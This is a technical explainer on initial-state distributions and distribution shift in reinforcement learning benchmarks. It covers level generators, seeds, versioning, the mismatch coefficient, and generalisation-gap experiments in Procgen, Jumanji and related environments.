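| PacMan | Loads the same map | 1 |

The first four sample initial states by rule. InstaDeep's *Traveling Salesman Problem (TSP) Environment*, documentation from the company where Jumanji began, describes a rule that draws each city coordinate uniformly between 0 and 1. A user who wants clustered cities can replace the rule, and the agent can still get a new map in every episode. But sampling by rule doesn't guarantee variety. An agent that plays 2048 a few hundred times has probably seen every opening board, so a test with fresh seeds gives it new tiles during play but no new openings. Even the cube with three random turns has so few starting states that an agent can see them all in training.

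Sokoban draws its initial states from a stored dataset. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse, and many layouts have no solution, so a ready-made collection of levels is useful. InstaDeep's *Sokoban Environment* uses Boxoban, a collection that DeepMind published. According to the *boxoban levels* repository, the "unfiltered" puzzles are split into 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and there are also medium and hard levels. Jumanji's registered version draws from the unfiltered training set, so a user who trains and evaluates an agent on it is testing on training levels. To use the other levels, the user has to supply a different generator.

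Similarly, InstaDeep's *Sudoku* loads a database of mixed-difficulty puzzles unless the user passes in a generator. Stored levels let every research group use the same test set and inspect the levels in advance, but any start outside the file has probability zero.

The generator in InstaDeep's *PacMan Environment* reads a map drawn in text characters, and the same map always produces the same initial state, whatever the seed. Users can draw new maps and test an agent on them, but they have to write their own code to sample from a distribution over maps.

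### What other benchmarks let users control

Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym, standardises how users request an initial state, but not which states they can request. According to Gymnasium's *Env*, the reset function has two optional arguments, `seed` and `options`. The seed restarts the environment's random number generator. The options are a dictionary of extra instructions, and which ones work, if any, depends on the environment. One environment might let the user place the agent in a given cell, while another might ignore the dictionary.

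Each Gymnasium environment stores its own random number generator, which advances with every draw. The documentation recommends passing a seed once, right after creating the environment, and never again. A training loop that passes `seed=0` at every reset runs without an error, but it resets the generator each time, so every episode begins in the same state.

It can make sense to go against that advice when testing. If the environment also draws random numbers during play, two agents that began with the same seed face different starts from the second episode on, because the agent that survives longer uses more of those numbers. Passing a seed from a fixed list at each test reset (1,001, then 1,002 and so on) gives both agents the same starts.

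Procgen, OpenAI's suite of 16 games with generated levels, identifies each level by its seed. `start_level` sets the lowest seed and `num_levels` sets how many seeds to use, so values of 0 and 500 give levels 0 to 499. Setting `num_levels` to 0, the default, removes the limit. `distribution_mode` selects an easy or hard version of a game, and some games have extra versions that test memory or exploration. Other options remove the backgrounds or restrict the artwork to one theme. To get levels with, say, wider gaps between platforms, the user has to edit the C++ code and rebuild the game.

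In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, all transitions are deterministic. The level seed determines the layout and also influences behaviour during play, so that even the enemies in the game Chaser make pseudorandom decisions that depend on it. This is close to Ng and Jordan's construction, which puts all of the environment's chance in the initial state.

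The US Army Research Laboratory's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* extends Procgen by making some of the level code adjustable. The user can withhold a chosen share of the backgrounds, player images, enemy images or platform difficulties from training or testing. For ordered quantities, the user can withhold either the high end or a middle range. Not every game supports every option, and Chaser and Plunder support none.

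RL4CO, a library for routing and other optimisation problems, lets users set the sampling rule directly. Its environments accept either a generator or a dictionary of settings for one, as in RL4CO's *Routing Problems*. In its examples, a user chooses the number of locations and either names a distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread, or passes in a custom sampler. One ready-made sampler mixes uniform maps with clustered ones. Users can also replace the generator in an existing environment. In Jumanji, users write a new generator as a Python class, as Bonnet and colleagues did for three kinds of irregular map.

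A simple setting can change more than the user intended. The RL4CO example for normally distributed cities uses a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about 12% of points drawn from that distribution fall inside the unit square, where routing benchmarks usually put their cities. Unless something rescales the map, an agent trained on uniform maps faces cities that are both spread over a much larger area and arranged in a different pattern, and its score alone won't show which change caused any drop in performance.

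Hjelm, Mazoure and colleagues (2022), in *The Sandbox Environment for Generalizable Agent Research (SEGAR)*, object that level generators like Procgen's are long programs full of branches, which makes it hard to work out the distribution of levels they produce. SEGAR is a two-dimensional physics world in which objects have properties such as mass, charge and position. The user gives the initial value of each property a known distribution with adjustable parameters, for example a normal distribution for the mass of a ball.

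With known formulas for μ and ρ, a researcher can calculate how likely a particular test start was in training, or how far apart the two distributions are. A researcher using Procgen can generate and inspect a million levels, but has no formula for the probability of any one. SEGAR's approach requires a world that a list of properties can describe, which is much easier for balls on a plane than for a platform game where every gap must be jumpable.

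### Levels with no solution

Random layouts can be unsolvable. In Connector, wires have to link pairs of cells without crossing, and Bonnet and colleagues describe its reset as placing all the wire ends uniformly at random. If one wire has to join the top left corner to the bottom right, and another the top right to the bottom left, they must cross, so no agent can connect both. In experiments on larger boards, the team instead used a generator based on random walks. If a generator first draws each wire as a random walk that avoids the others, then erases everything but the two ends, at least one solution exists.

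Several Jumanji environments work backwards from a solution in this way. The Rubik's Cube generator scrambles a solved cube. In BinPack, where the agent loads boxes into a container, the generator cuts a full container into boxes, which guarantees that a perfect packing exists. An agent could learn to rely on this, although real shipments seldom fill a container exactly.

Procgen doesn't guarantee solvable levels, though Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99% were solvable in every game. Procgen's documentation now lists known faults. In about 0.5% of CaveFlyer levels, the player appears next to an enemy and dies in one step whatever it does. In about 7% of Jumper levels, the player appears on top of an enemy or the goal, and the episode ends after one step. A few Miner levels have a diamond or an exit that the player can't reach. OpenAI left these faults in place so that new results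 would stay comparable with published ones.

Levels that end immediately make agents look more alike. If a share u of the levels gives every agent the same result, the measured generalisation gap is only (1 − u) times the gap on the remaining levels. For Jumper, u is 0.07, so a 3-point gap on the remaining levels is measured as 2.79 points. The number of such levels also varies between training sets. A set of 500 Jumper levels contains 35 of them on average but could easily contain anywhere from about 24 to 46, which changes the highest possible training score by a few per cent. Either effect could matter when two algorithms have similar scores, though neither matters much when the gap is large.

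A generator can also fail to produce the distribution its name suggests. RL4CO has a generator for the maximum coverage problem, where the task is to pick a few sets that together cover as many valuable items as possible. The user can ask for uniformly distributed set sizes, but according to a comment in the code, the result isn't quite uniform because the generator sometimes picks the same item twice and then removes the duplicate. Drawing 10 times from 20 items, for example, leaves only about 8 different ones on average, so large sets are rarer than the user asked for. Plotting a batch of generated instances, as the RL4CO example does with 100, is an easy way to look for such discrepancies.

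### Seeds that overlap

With Procgen, it is easy to train on test levels by mistake. Its training code includes one command for the paper's 500 levels and another for a different 500, starting at level 1,000. If a researcher tests on the second set and later enlarges the training set to 2,000 levels, training will cover levels 0 to 1,999, which include every test level.

Cobbe and colleagues trained on 500 levels and tested on the full distribution, which includes those 500. With billions of possible seeds, the chance that a given test level is also a training level is less than one in a million, so the overlap is harmless.

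Different seeds can produce the same state. A thousand seeds for the corridor's default generator yield only four starting cells, and a thousand seeds for 2048 yield at most 32 boards. Comparing the generated states is therefore safer than comparing lists of seeds, but the comparison has to ignore any stored random key, because two states that differ only in that key look identical to the agent.

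In JAX, reusing a random key can also repeat initial states by mistake. An example from InstaDeep splits one key into seven to start seven parallel games of Snake. If all seven games received the original key, they would begin identically. Likewise, if a script builds its training and test keys from seed 0 in the same way, the test will begin with initial states that the agent has already trained on.

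Training and test levels come from the same distribution even when their seeds don't overlap, as the US Army Research Laboratory points out about the standard Procgen test.

### Versions that change silently

A seed reproduces an initial state only if the generator's code stays the same. Jumanji gives each registered environment a version suffix, such as Snake-v1. Bonnet and colleagues promise on the software's download page to raise this number whenever a change might affect learning results. Since the Jumanji paper, PacMan has gone from v0 to v1, GraphColoring from v0 to v1 and Connector from v2 to v3, so scores from the paper and the current release may come from different environments.

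An environment's version suffix doesn't record every change. Release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms list a correction to how Jumanji's maze generator defined width and height, which would matter for any maze that isn't square, but the maze environment is still at v0. FlatPack also stayed at v0 after a later release fixed a number-type error that had broken its training. Anyone reproducing a result therefore needs the version of the whole package as well as the environment's suffix. Procgen's documentation also advises pinning one exact version of the library. Ports can differ from the original too. EnvPool's version of Procgen has a `use_easy_jump` option that isn't in OpenAI's list.

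Stored levels can change without any change to the code. In the Hugging Face repository that holds InstaDeep's Sokoban levels, mvictor96 deleted the level files and renamed others to take their places. The change is titled *Upload 6 files* and has no description. Code that loads `unfiltered-train.npy` runs the same before and after, whether or not the levels are the same. A checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents, would reveal a difference. A paper can record one for each level file in a single line of its appendix.

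### The cost of resets on accelerators

Jumanji is fast because a graphics processor or similar chip can run thousands of copies of an environment at once. The copies finish their episodes at different times, so some need a reset while others are still running. The wrapper in InstaDeep's *Wrappers* is a layer of code around the environment that takes a step, checks whether the episode has ended, and automatically resets the environment if it has.

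This takes much more computation when JAX batches the code. All the copies in a batch must run the same instructions at the same time, so one copy can't follow the "reset" branch while another follows the "carry on" branch. JAX therefore runs both branches for every copy and keeps whichever result applies. Every copy computes a complete new initial state at every step and nearly always discards it. gxm, another JAX library, does the same by design, because it keeps array shapes fixed.

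The waste hardly matters when a reset takes little computation. But in Jumanji's Rubik's Cube, a reset takes about 100 times as much computation as a step, because it has to apply a series of turns. Bonnet and colleagues therefore provide a second wrapper, `VmapAutoResetWrapper`. It batches only the step function, then loops through the copies and resets those that have finished.

For example, if 1,000 cubes run episodes of 200 steps, an average of five episodes end at each step. This example counts a step as one unit of work and a reset as 100.

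- The first wrapper does 1,000 steps and 1,000 resets each time, which comes to 101,000 units.
- The second does 1,000 steps and 5 resets, which comes to 1,500 units, or about one sixty-seventh as much.

The saving in time can be much smaller, or even negative, because a loop handles copies one at a time. A chip with room for all 1,000 cubes at once would finish the first wrapper's work in 101 units, the time of one step and one reset. The second wrapper would need 501 units, for one step and five resets in a row. Real chips fall between these extremes. The loop does best when episodes seldom end or when the batch is too large for the chip to process at once.

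Published speeds can leave out reset time. Bonnet and colleagues excluded resets when they measured each environment's steps per second, because reset times vary so much between environments. Training may therefore be far slower than those figures if a user writes an elaborate generator, such as one that runs a solver to check each level. Preparing the levels in advance makes each reset a quick lookup, but an agent trained on a file of 10,000 prepared cubes only ever starts from those 10,000.

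## What counts as a shift in the initial-state distribution

The initial-state distribution shifts when μ ≠ ρ, meaning that at least one initial state has a different probability in testing than in training. This definition covers both a small change in how often the agent starts in a familiar cell and a test whose initial states all had zero probability in training. These tests measure very different things, so it isn't enough to report that an agent "coped with a shift".

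### New draws, new frequencies and new states

The support of a distribution is the set of states with probability above zero. Suppose an agent trains in the five-cell corridor with starts drawn uniformly from cells 1 to 4. A test that draws new starts uniformly from the same four cells involves no shift, though the test score may still differ a little from the training score by chance.

Now let the test start in cell 1 70% of the time and in cells 2, 3 and 4 10% of the time each. The support is the same but the frequencies have changed. The policy that goes right everywhere except in cell 2 still fails from cells 1 and 2, so its average falls from 0.5 to 0.2. It behaves exactly as before in every cell. For any fixed policy, the change in score is

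J_ρ(π) − J_μ(π) = Σₛ (ρ(s) − μ(s)) · v_π(s)

A researcher who had recorded the policy's score separately for each starting cell could have predicted the 0.2 without running the test.

Reweighting earlier scores doesn't work if μ covers only cells 3 and 4 and the test starts in cell 1. There are no earlier scores from cell 1, so the researcher has to run the test.

Whether test states fall outside the training support also depends on the direction of the change. A seven-turn scramble of a Rubik's Cube can include two turns that are each immediately reversed, so it can produce every cube that a three-turn scramble can. An agent trained on seven turns and tested on three therefore sees only cubes within the training support, though at different frequencies, while an agent trained on three turns and tested on seven mostly sees cubes outside it.

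When an agent trains on a finite set of levels, whether a test counts as a shift depends on whether the initial-state distribution μ refers to the level generator or to the training set. Kirk and colleagues class the Procgen test, with 200 fixed training levels, as a test on the same distribution because one generator produced all the levels. But nearly all the test levels are absent from the training set, so the test is a shift if μ refers to that set. A test on platform gaps wider than any the training generator makes is a shift under either definition.

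### Outside the support but not unfamiliar

μ controls only where episodes begin. An agent that always starts in cell 1 passes through cell 3 on its way to the reward, so a test from cell 3 is outside the support of μ but shows the agent nothing new.

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) defines a state as reachable if some sequence of actions from a training start state has a non-zero chance of leading to it. An agent can never move from a reachable state to an unreachable one. A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is therefore also optimal in any test whose start states are all reachable.

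Training gives an agent little reason to learn what to do in reachable states that a good policy avoids. An agent that starts in cell 4 can reach cell 1 by going left three times, but it has no reason to do so once it has learned to go right.

Weltevrede and colleagues tested this on a small grid divided into four rooms. Each start consisted of the agent's position and direction, the goal's position and the doorway layout. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on 40 starts for 500,000 steps. The agent acted randomly at first, and the team varied how long it took to phase out the random actions, from 50,000 steps to the full 500,000. The agent kept all its experience in memory and continued to learn from it.

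The team then used two sets of 40 new starts. In one, they changed only the agent's position and direction, so every start was reachable from training. In the other, they also replaced the doorway layout with one the agent had never seen, which made every start unreachable. Over 100 repetitions, longer exploration hardly affected training scores but raised scores on both test sets. The argument about reachable states explains only the gain on the reachable starts. The team attributes the gain on the unreachable ones to varied experience giving the neural network a more general internal representation of the rooms.

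### The five components

Wibowo and colleagues derive the five components that can shift by writing out the joint probability of the state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r in one step.

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

At the first step of an episode, p(s) is the initial-state distribution. At later steps, the state comes from the previous transition, so p(s) adds nothing new. The table gives an example of each in the corridor, next to the change the team made in its experiment.

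| Component | Example in the corridor | Change in the Gridworld experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Episodes start in cell 1 instead of cell 4 | The agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom |
| Observation | The sensor shows cell 3 when the agent is in cell 2 | The agent's view of its surroundings is offset by one cell in both directions |
| Policy implementation | Cheaper hardware rounds the policy's numbers and sometimes picks another action | The program rounds the network's outputs before choosing an action |
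| Transitions | The floor becomes slippery | Obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still |
| Reward | Cell 5 pays 2 instead of 1 | Rewards for a move, a collision and the target go from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1 |

Under this definition, new data alone do not count as a shift. An agent that visits different cells because it has learned a better policy is still in the same environment. Obstacles that move by a fixed rule don't cause a shift either, but replacing the rule does.

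Two shifts can also cancel out in the agent's initial observations. In an example from the paper, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera mirrors the picture. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases and can detect the difference only from the mirrored effect of its own movements. Comparing μ and ρ in the reset code is safer than inferring them from the agent's observations.

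### One change at a time in a Gridworld

Wibowo and colleagues made all five changes in a 30×30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. The agent sees only the cells around it and can move in four directions or stay put. They compared DQN with two other learning algorithms, A2C and PPO. A2C adjusts the policy directly, using an estimate of how good each state is. PPO works like A2C but limits how much the policy can change in one update.

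Each agent trained for 250 episodes in the original grid. The team then changed one component and continued training for another 150 episodes. They ran every combination five times, plus a comparison in which nothing changed. The table gives the success rate over the last 50 episodes, with the team's "shift adaptation score" in brackets.

| Component changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
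| Initial state | 48% (0.449) | 81% (0.716) | 62% (0.569) |
| Observation | 61% (0.530) | 65% (0.578) | 90% (0.733) |
| Policy implementation | 77% (0.756) | 78% (0.736) | 83% (0.777) |
| Transitions | 91% (0.837) | 44% (0.446) | 40% (0.386) |
| Reward | 68% (0.657) | 61% (0.605) | 62% (0.544) |

DQN did worst when the starting side changed, ending at half its earlier success rate, while A2C returned to its earlier rate. A2C and PPO did worst with moving obstacles, but DQN nearly recovered. No algorithm had the best adaptation score for every component, so a study that tested only one component would have favoured whichever algorithm adapted best to that component.

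The adaptation score runs from 0 to 1:

score = √(Z_final · Z_end) / (1 + (T/H) · (1 − G) · (1 − Z_end))

Z_end is the success rate at the end, and G is the rise from the lowest point to the end. H is the 150 episodes after the change, and T is the number of episodes the agent needed to reach 90% success (or H, if it needed to recover and never did). Z_final is the average success rate after the change, moved part of the way towards the average before the change, so it partly reflects earlier performance. After the change of starting side, DQN averaged 0.553, but its Z_final was 0.694 because it had done well before. The plain success rates are easier to interpret.

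PPO seems to have still been improving at episode 250, because it ended with a higher score under an offset view than it had before the change. Comparing its scores before and after therefore understates how much the changes hurt its performance. Results also varied widely between the five runs, and the team notes that several differences between algorithms are small compared with this variation.

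The experiment measures how well agents relearn, whereas a test on held-out starts measures how well they perform without relearning. The paper also reports the immediate impact, which is the change in success rate from the last episode before the shift to the first one after it. But the success rate is a running average over 50 episodes, so one failure can lower it by at most 0.02. DQN's figure for the new starting side was −0.020, so the first episode from the right-hand side failed in all five runs, but five episodes are too few to conclude much more.

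### New weather and new roads

For shifts without relearning, Wibowo and colleagues went back to published results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for agents that act on camera images. In its driving task, agents trained on highways in the CARLA simulator. The benchmark then tested them in new weather and lighting, and on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. RL-ViGen presents all of this as visual generalisation. Wibowo's team classes it as a shift in the initial state, because the simulator sets the weather and the roads at reset. These are the returns for four of the seven training methods:

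| Method | Training | Easy weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | New roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 90 | 98 | 65 | 22 | 3.3 |
| SRM | 92 | 90 | 63 | 45 | 13 |
| PIE-G | 90 | 57 | 58 | 22 | 12 |
| DrQ | 38 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 |

The training figures are approximate, since the team read them off published graphs.

SVEA's performance did not drop in easy weather, but it lost nearly all of its performance on new roads, although both changes affect the same component. So even "robust to initial-state shift" is too broad a claim for an agent tested on one kind of change.

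The paper singles out DrQ for consistency because its largest loss was 58%, while every other method lost more than 85% in at least one condition. But percentage losses favour agents with mediocre original scores, and DrQ's original score was much lower than the others'. SRM drove better than DrQ in all three kinds of weather, and on the new roads DrQ led by only 16 to 13.

### Is friction part of the initial state?

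Fog can correctly be classified as a change to either the initial-state distribution or the observations, depending on what the researcher includes in the state. The second classification may seem more natural because fog changes what a driver can see. In their driving example, Kirk and colleagues treat weather and lighting as changes to the observations, road surfaces as changes to the transitions, and only the location as a change to the initial-state distribution.

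A contextual Markov decision process makes this choice explicit. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, each state has two parts, (x, c). The context c stays fixed for the whole episode and x is everything else. The environment first draws a context and then a starting x to go with it:

μ(x, c) = p(c) · p(x | c)

The context can be a seed, a map, a coefficient of friction or a list of such settings. It stays fixed during an episode and can influence the observations, transitions and rewards.

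In the corridor, let c be "dry" or "slippery", where a slippery floor makes one move in ten fail. If the state includes c, a single transition function covers both floors. Going right leads from (cell 2, dry) to (cell 3, dry) with probability 1, and from (cell 2, slippery) to (cell 3, slippery) with probability 0.9. Training on dry floors and testing on slippery ones then changes only the initial-state distribution. If the state is just the cell number, the same test produces the same episodes and scores, but it counts as a shift in the transitions because the probability of getting from cell 2 to cell 3 by going right drops from 1 to 0.9.

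Researchers use both descriptions. *Explore-Go* includes the context in the state and draws it with the rest of the initial state. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) treats each value of gravity or friction as a variation in the transition dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues are not quite consistent. Their list of earlier studies classes changed friction as a shift in transitions but changed maze layouts as a shift in the initial state, even though both walls and friction can be fixed at reset and determine where each move leads.

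If the initial state is the complete condition of the environment, it includes friction set at reset. When a paper uses a narrower meaning that excludes friction, its "dynamics shift" may be a change that users of another benchmark would make with a custom initial-state generator. Researchers can avoid confusion by naming the setting, giving its training and test values, and stating whether it stays fixed during an episode.

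The classification also leaves out whether the agent can see the context. Walls are usually visible in the observation, but friction often isn't, so the agent has to infer it from failed moves, which takes memory. An agent could be good at reading unfamiliar maps but bad at noticing a slippery floor, although both tests shift the initial state.

No action can change the context, so every state with an unfamiliar context is unreachable in Weltevrede's sense. An agent that trains only on dry floors can't reach a slippery one, however much it explores.

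The random seed could in principle be a context too, which would move all randomness into the initial state, as in Ng and Jordan's construction. Kirk and colleagues exclude it because nobody controls the seed of a random process outside a simulator.

### Measuring the mismatch

Theorists have a number for how poorly a set of training starts covers what a test requires. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, studied algorithms that improve a policy step by step in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. That direction is called the gradient. Their measure begins with the states that the best policy π* passes through when episodes start from ρ:

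d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s)

This is the discounted share of time that π* spends in state s. Time t counts for γᵗ, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The distribution mismatch coefficient is the largest ratio between this share and the probability of starting there in training:

D = maxₛ d(s) / μ(s)

This example uses the corridor with γ = 0.9 and a test that always starts in cell 1. It ignores the 20-move limit and treats cell 5 as absorbing, so the agent stays there once it arrives. Under the best policy, the agent is in cell 1 at time 0, in cell 2 at time 1 and so on, and in cell 5 from time 4 onwards.

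| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d(s) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.0729 | 0.6561 |
| d(s) / μ(s), with μ uniform over all five cells | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.3645 | 3.2805 |
| d(s) / μ(s), with μ uniform over cells 2 to 5 | infinite | 0.36 | 0.324 | 0.2916 | 2.6244 |

The uniform μ gives a coefficient of about 3.28. Leaving out cell 1 makes it infinite.

Cell 5 dominates the first result even though no decision there matters. It also makes the coefficient infinite for the corridor's usual starts in cells 1 to 4. Leaving out the final state and rescaling the other shares to add up to 1 avoids both problems, and a uniform μ over cells 1 to 4 then has a coefficient of about 1.16. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, also rescale shares of time this way for tasks that end. However,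 they use "distribution mismatch" to mean the difference between counting an agent's visits to states with and without discounting.

Xiao (2022) points out in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* that this kind of ratio is asymmetric and is finite only if the support of μ contains every state in the other distribution. With a uniform μ, it can't exceed the number of states, which is five here. Its minimum is 1, when μ equals d, but setting μ to d requires already knowing how the best policy behaves.

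### What the coefficient guarantees

The coefficient appears in a theorem about how long learning takes. Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy stored as a table of action probabilities, rewards between 0 and 1, and an algorithm that knows the exact gradient of the return from μ. They prove that at least one of the policies it finds in T steps is within ε of the best possible return from ρ, provided that

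T > 64 · γ · |S| · |A| · D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ · ε²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The coefficient enters as a square, so doubling it multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by four.

Training from the initial-state distribution μ improves the policy in each state in proportion to how often the current policy visits that state. If the agent starts in cell 4 and always goes right, the gradient is zero in cells 1 to 3. The algorithm then stops as though it had finished, even if the policy goes left in all three. Unless training visits the states that the best policy visits, a small gradient does not show that the policy is good.

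When the coefficient is infinite, the theorem gives no guarantee, but learning may still succeed. The proof first derives a tighter bound that divides d(s) by the share of time the current policy spends in s, instead of by μ(s). An agent that starts in cell 4 but still goes left half the time does visit cell 1, so this ratio is finite. The ratio grows as the agent learns to go right and visits cell 1 less often.

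A second result in the paper shows how serious poor coverage can be. The environment is a chain in which every episode starts at one end and only the far end gives a reward. Each state has four actions, only one of which leads forward, and the policy chooses it less than a quarter of the time. With a chain of 602 states, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, which computers would normally treat as zero, yet the policy's value is at least 75 below the best, on a scale from 0 to 601. Other algorithms, which seek out rarely visited states, can solve the chain efficiently.

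For the corridor, the theorem's bound is far too loose to be of practical use. With D = 3.28 and ε = 0.1, it is about 620 billion steps for a problem with 16 deterministic policies. Xiao proved a faster rate that replaces ε² with ε and (1 − γ)⁶ with (1 − γ)⁵, which would reduce this roughly a hundredfold if the constants were equal. The natural policy gradient is a variant that corrects for how often the agent visits each state. With a tabular policy and exact gradients, its bound doesn't include the coefficient. Agarwal and colleagues' bound for it is 2 / ((1 − γ)² · ε), or 2,000 steps here. If the policy can't represent the best behaviour exactly, the coefficient reappears in the bound and multiplies the approximation error.

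None of these results predicts how a neural network will extrapolate. In a table, what the agent learns about one state has no effect on its behaviour in another, but a network treats similar states alike, which may help or hurt in a state it has never seen. In the four-room experiment, the coefficient for the unseen doorway layouts was infinite for every agent, because training never started in those layouts, yet the agents that had explored more still scored higher. The coefficient is also infinite for good and bad agents alike in most tests on new game levels.

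### Shift or difficulty

A lower test score can also mean that the test's starting states are harder. Bonnet and colleagues' Rubik's Cube agents faced no shift, yet their success rate fell from 98.7% on cubes scrambled with three turns to 21.3% with seven and zero with nine.

Now suppose that someone tests the three-turn agent on seven-turn cubes and it solves 15% of them. (This figure is invented, since the paper doesn't report such a test.) The drop from 98.7% looks like a severe failure to generalise. But an agent that practised on seven-turn cubes solved only 21.3%. Write π_μ for the agent trained on μ and π_ρ for one trained on ρ. The drop then splits into two parts:

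J_μ(π_μ) − J_ρ(π_μ) = [J_μ(π_μ) − J_ρ(π_ρ)] + [J_ρ(π_ρ) − J_ρ(π_μ)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, 98.7 − 21.3 = 77.4 percentage points. The second is the loss from training on the wrong cubes, 21.3 − 15 = 6.3 points. More than nine-tenths of the drop would be due to difficulty rather than the shift.

Easy tests mislead in the opposite direction. Kirk and colleagues warn that a generalisation gap of zero doesn't prove perfect generalisation if the test set is easier than the training set. An agent could act less skilfully from unfamiliar starts and still score as well as it did in training because those starts are easier.

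In the Gridworld and driving results too, the new conditions may have been harder as well as unfamiliar. Wibowo and colleagues moved the agent's start from the bottom of the grid to the right side and left the target where it was, so the route may have become longer or more obstructed. Their comparison runs kept the old starting side, and they didn't train any agent from scratch on the right side. The driving results don't include an agent trained on roundabouts and tunnels, so we can't tell how much of SVEA's fall from 90 to 3.3 happened because the roads were unfamiliar and how much because they were difficult.

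A fair test therefore needs a reference agent with the same algorithm, network and amount of training, but trained and scored on ρ. If the test set is finite, the reference agent should train on other draws from ρ, or it may memorise solutions for the test states. Both agents need several training runs, since a difference of a few points could come from luck.

The reference agent shows what the algorithm can learn from the right starts, which may be much less than what is possible. At nine turns it solves no cubes, although every scrambled cube has a solution. A comparison at that depth therefore can't reveal any harm from training on easier cubes, and an agent trained on three turns might even score higher by solving a few cubes whose turns happened to cancel out. An exact solver, where one exists, shows how much room for improvement remains. It can't replace the reference agent, because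 the gap between the solver and the trained agent includes both the harm from the shift and whatever the algorithm would have failed to learn anyway.

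## Tests on unseen levels and wider starting ranges

The standard test of generalisation takes one level generator and two sets of seeds. An agent trains on a fixed set of levels, then plays others from the same generator without learning any further. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, write the generalisation gap in terms of the seeds. If N training seeds produce the initial states s₁ to s_N, and M test seeds produce s′₁ to s′_M, then

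gap = (1/N) Σᵢ v_π(sᵢ) − (1/M) Σⱼ v_π(s′ⱼ)

An agent that finishes 90% of its training levels and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. The same generator makes both sets, so the held-out levels are no harder on average. A large gap therefore suggests that the agent has memorised its training levels.

### How many training levels close the gap

OpenAI measured the generalisation gap in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The team trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth met a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Each agent was then tested on unseen levels for 10,000 episodes. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels overfitted substantially, and some overfitting remained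 even at 16,000. An agent with 16,000 levels still plays each one more than 100 times on average, which gives it many chances to memorise them.

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment in all 16 Procgen games with sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training scores also rose as the set grew beyond a certain size. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score, because there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues explain the rise by suggesting that easy levels in a large set prepare the agent for hard ones, if it generalises between training levels.

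Running that whole series for every new algorithm would take too much computation, so the team recommended training on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard version of a game, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy version. They picked 500 because generalisation starts to appear at around that number. Most agents therefore show a gap on this test by design. The test is useful for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't show how well an agent would do if it trained on plenty of levels.

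The same paper also includes an experiment with a setup much closer to the old Atari benchmarks. The agent always began on the same first level, moved on to the same second level if it succeeded, and started again if it failed. It rarely got past the 20th level. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores suggested steady progress, but a test with the levels shuffled showed that they had learned almost nothing that carried over.

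The number of levels an agent needs depends on how much varies between them. Zhang and colleagues found that about 10 training seeds were enough for Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and five were enough for Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a randomly placed box. When they added four decoy boxes to Thrower, a gap remained even with 100 seeds. The form of the observation also matters. In their cart-pole task, agents given the position and speed of the cart and pole as four numbers showed no overfitting, while agents given images clearly overfitted. In OpenAI's random mazes, a sizeable gap remained at 20,000 levels.

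### Starts outside the training range

A small gap shows only that the agent can handle more levels of the same kind. To test it on starts outside the training range, Zhang and colleagues multiplied Thrower's initial state by a factor m at test time. The simulator draws each starting value uniformly from a range, so a larger m widens that range. If a value normally lies between −a and a, m = 5 puts 80% of its test values outside the training range, and m = 100 puts 99% outside. The table shows average returns over 100 test seeds. Returns closer to zero are better.

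| Training seeds | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −95.5 | −97.2 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −77.9 | −78.4 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.6 | −54.7 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −53.7 | −54.1 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −49.2 | −51.4 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

Multipliers (m) up to 20 made little difference to performance, although most of those starts lay outside the training range. Every agent did worse at m = 100. The original range was probably so narrow that even with 20 times as much variation, the starts were still similar to those in training.

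More training seeds raised the scores in every column, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they improve generalisation. But the extra seeds didn't make the agent less sensitive to the wider starting range. The score fell by 9.2 points from m = 1 to m = 100, whether the agent had trained on one seed or 100. The team didn't train a reference agent at m = 100, so part of this drop may come from starts that are harder for any agent.

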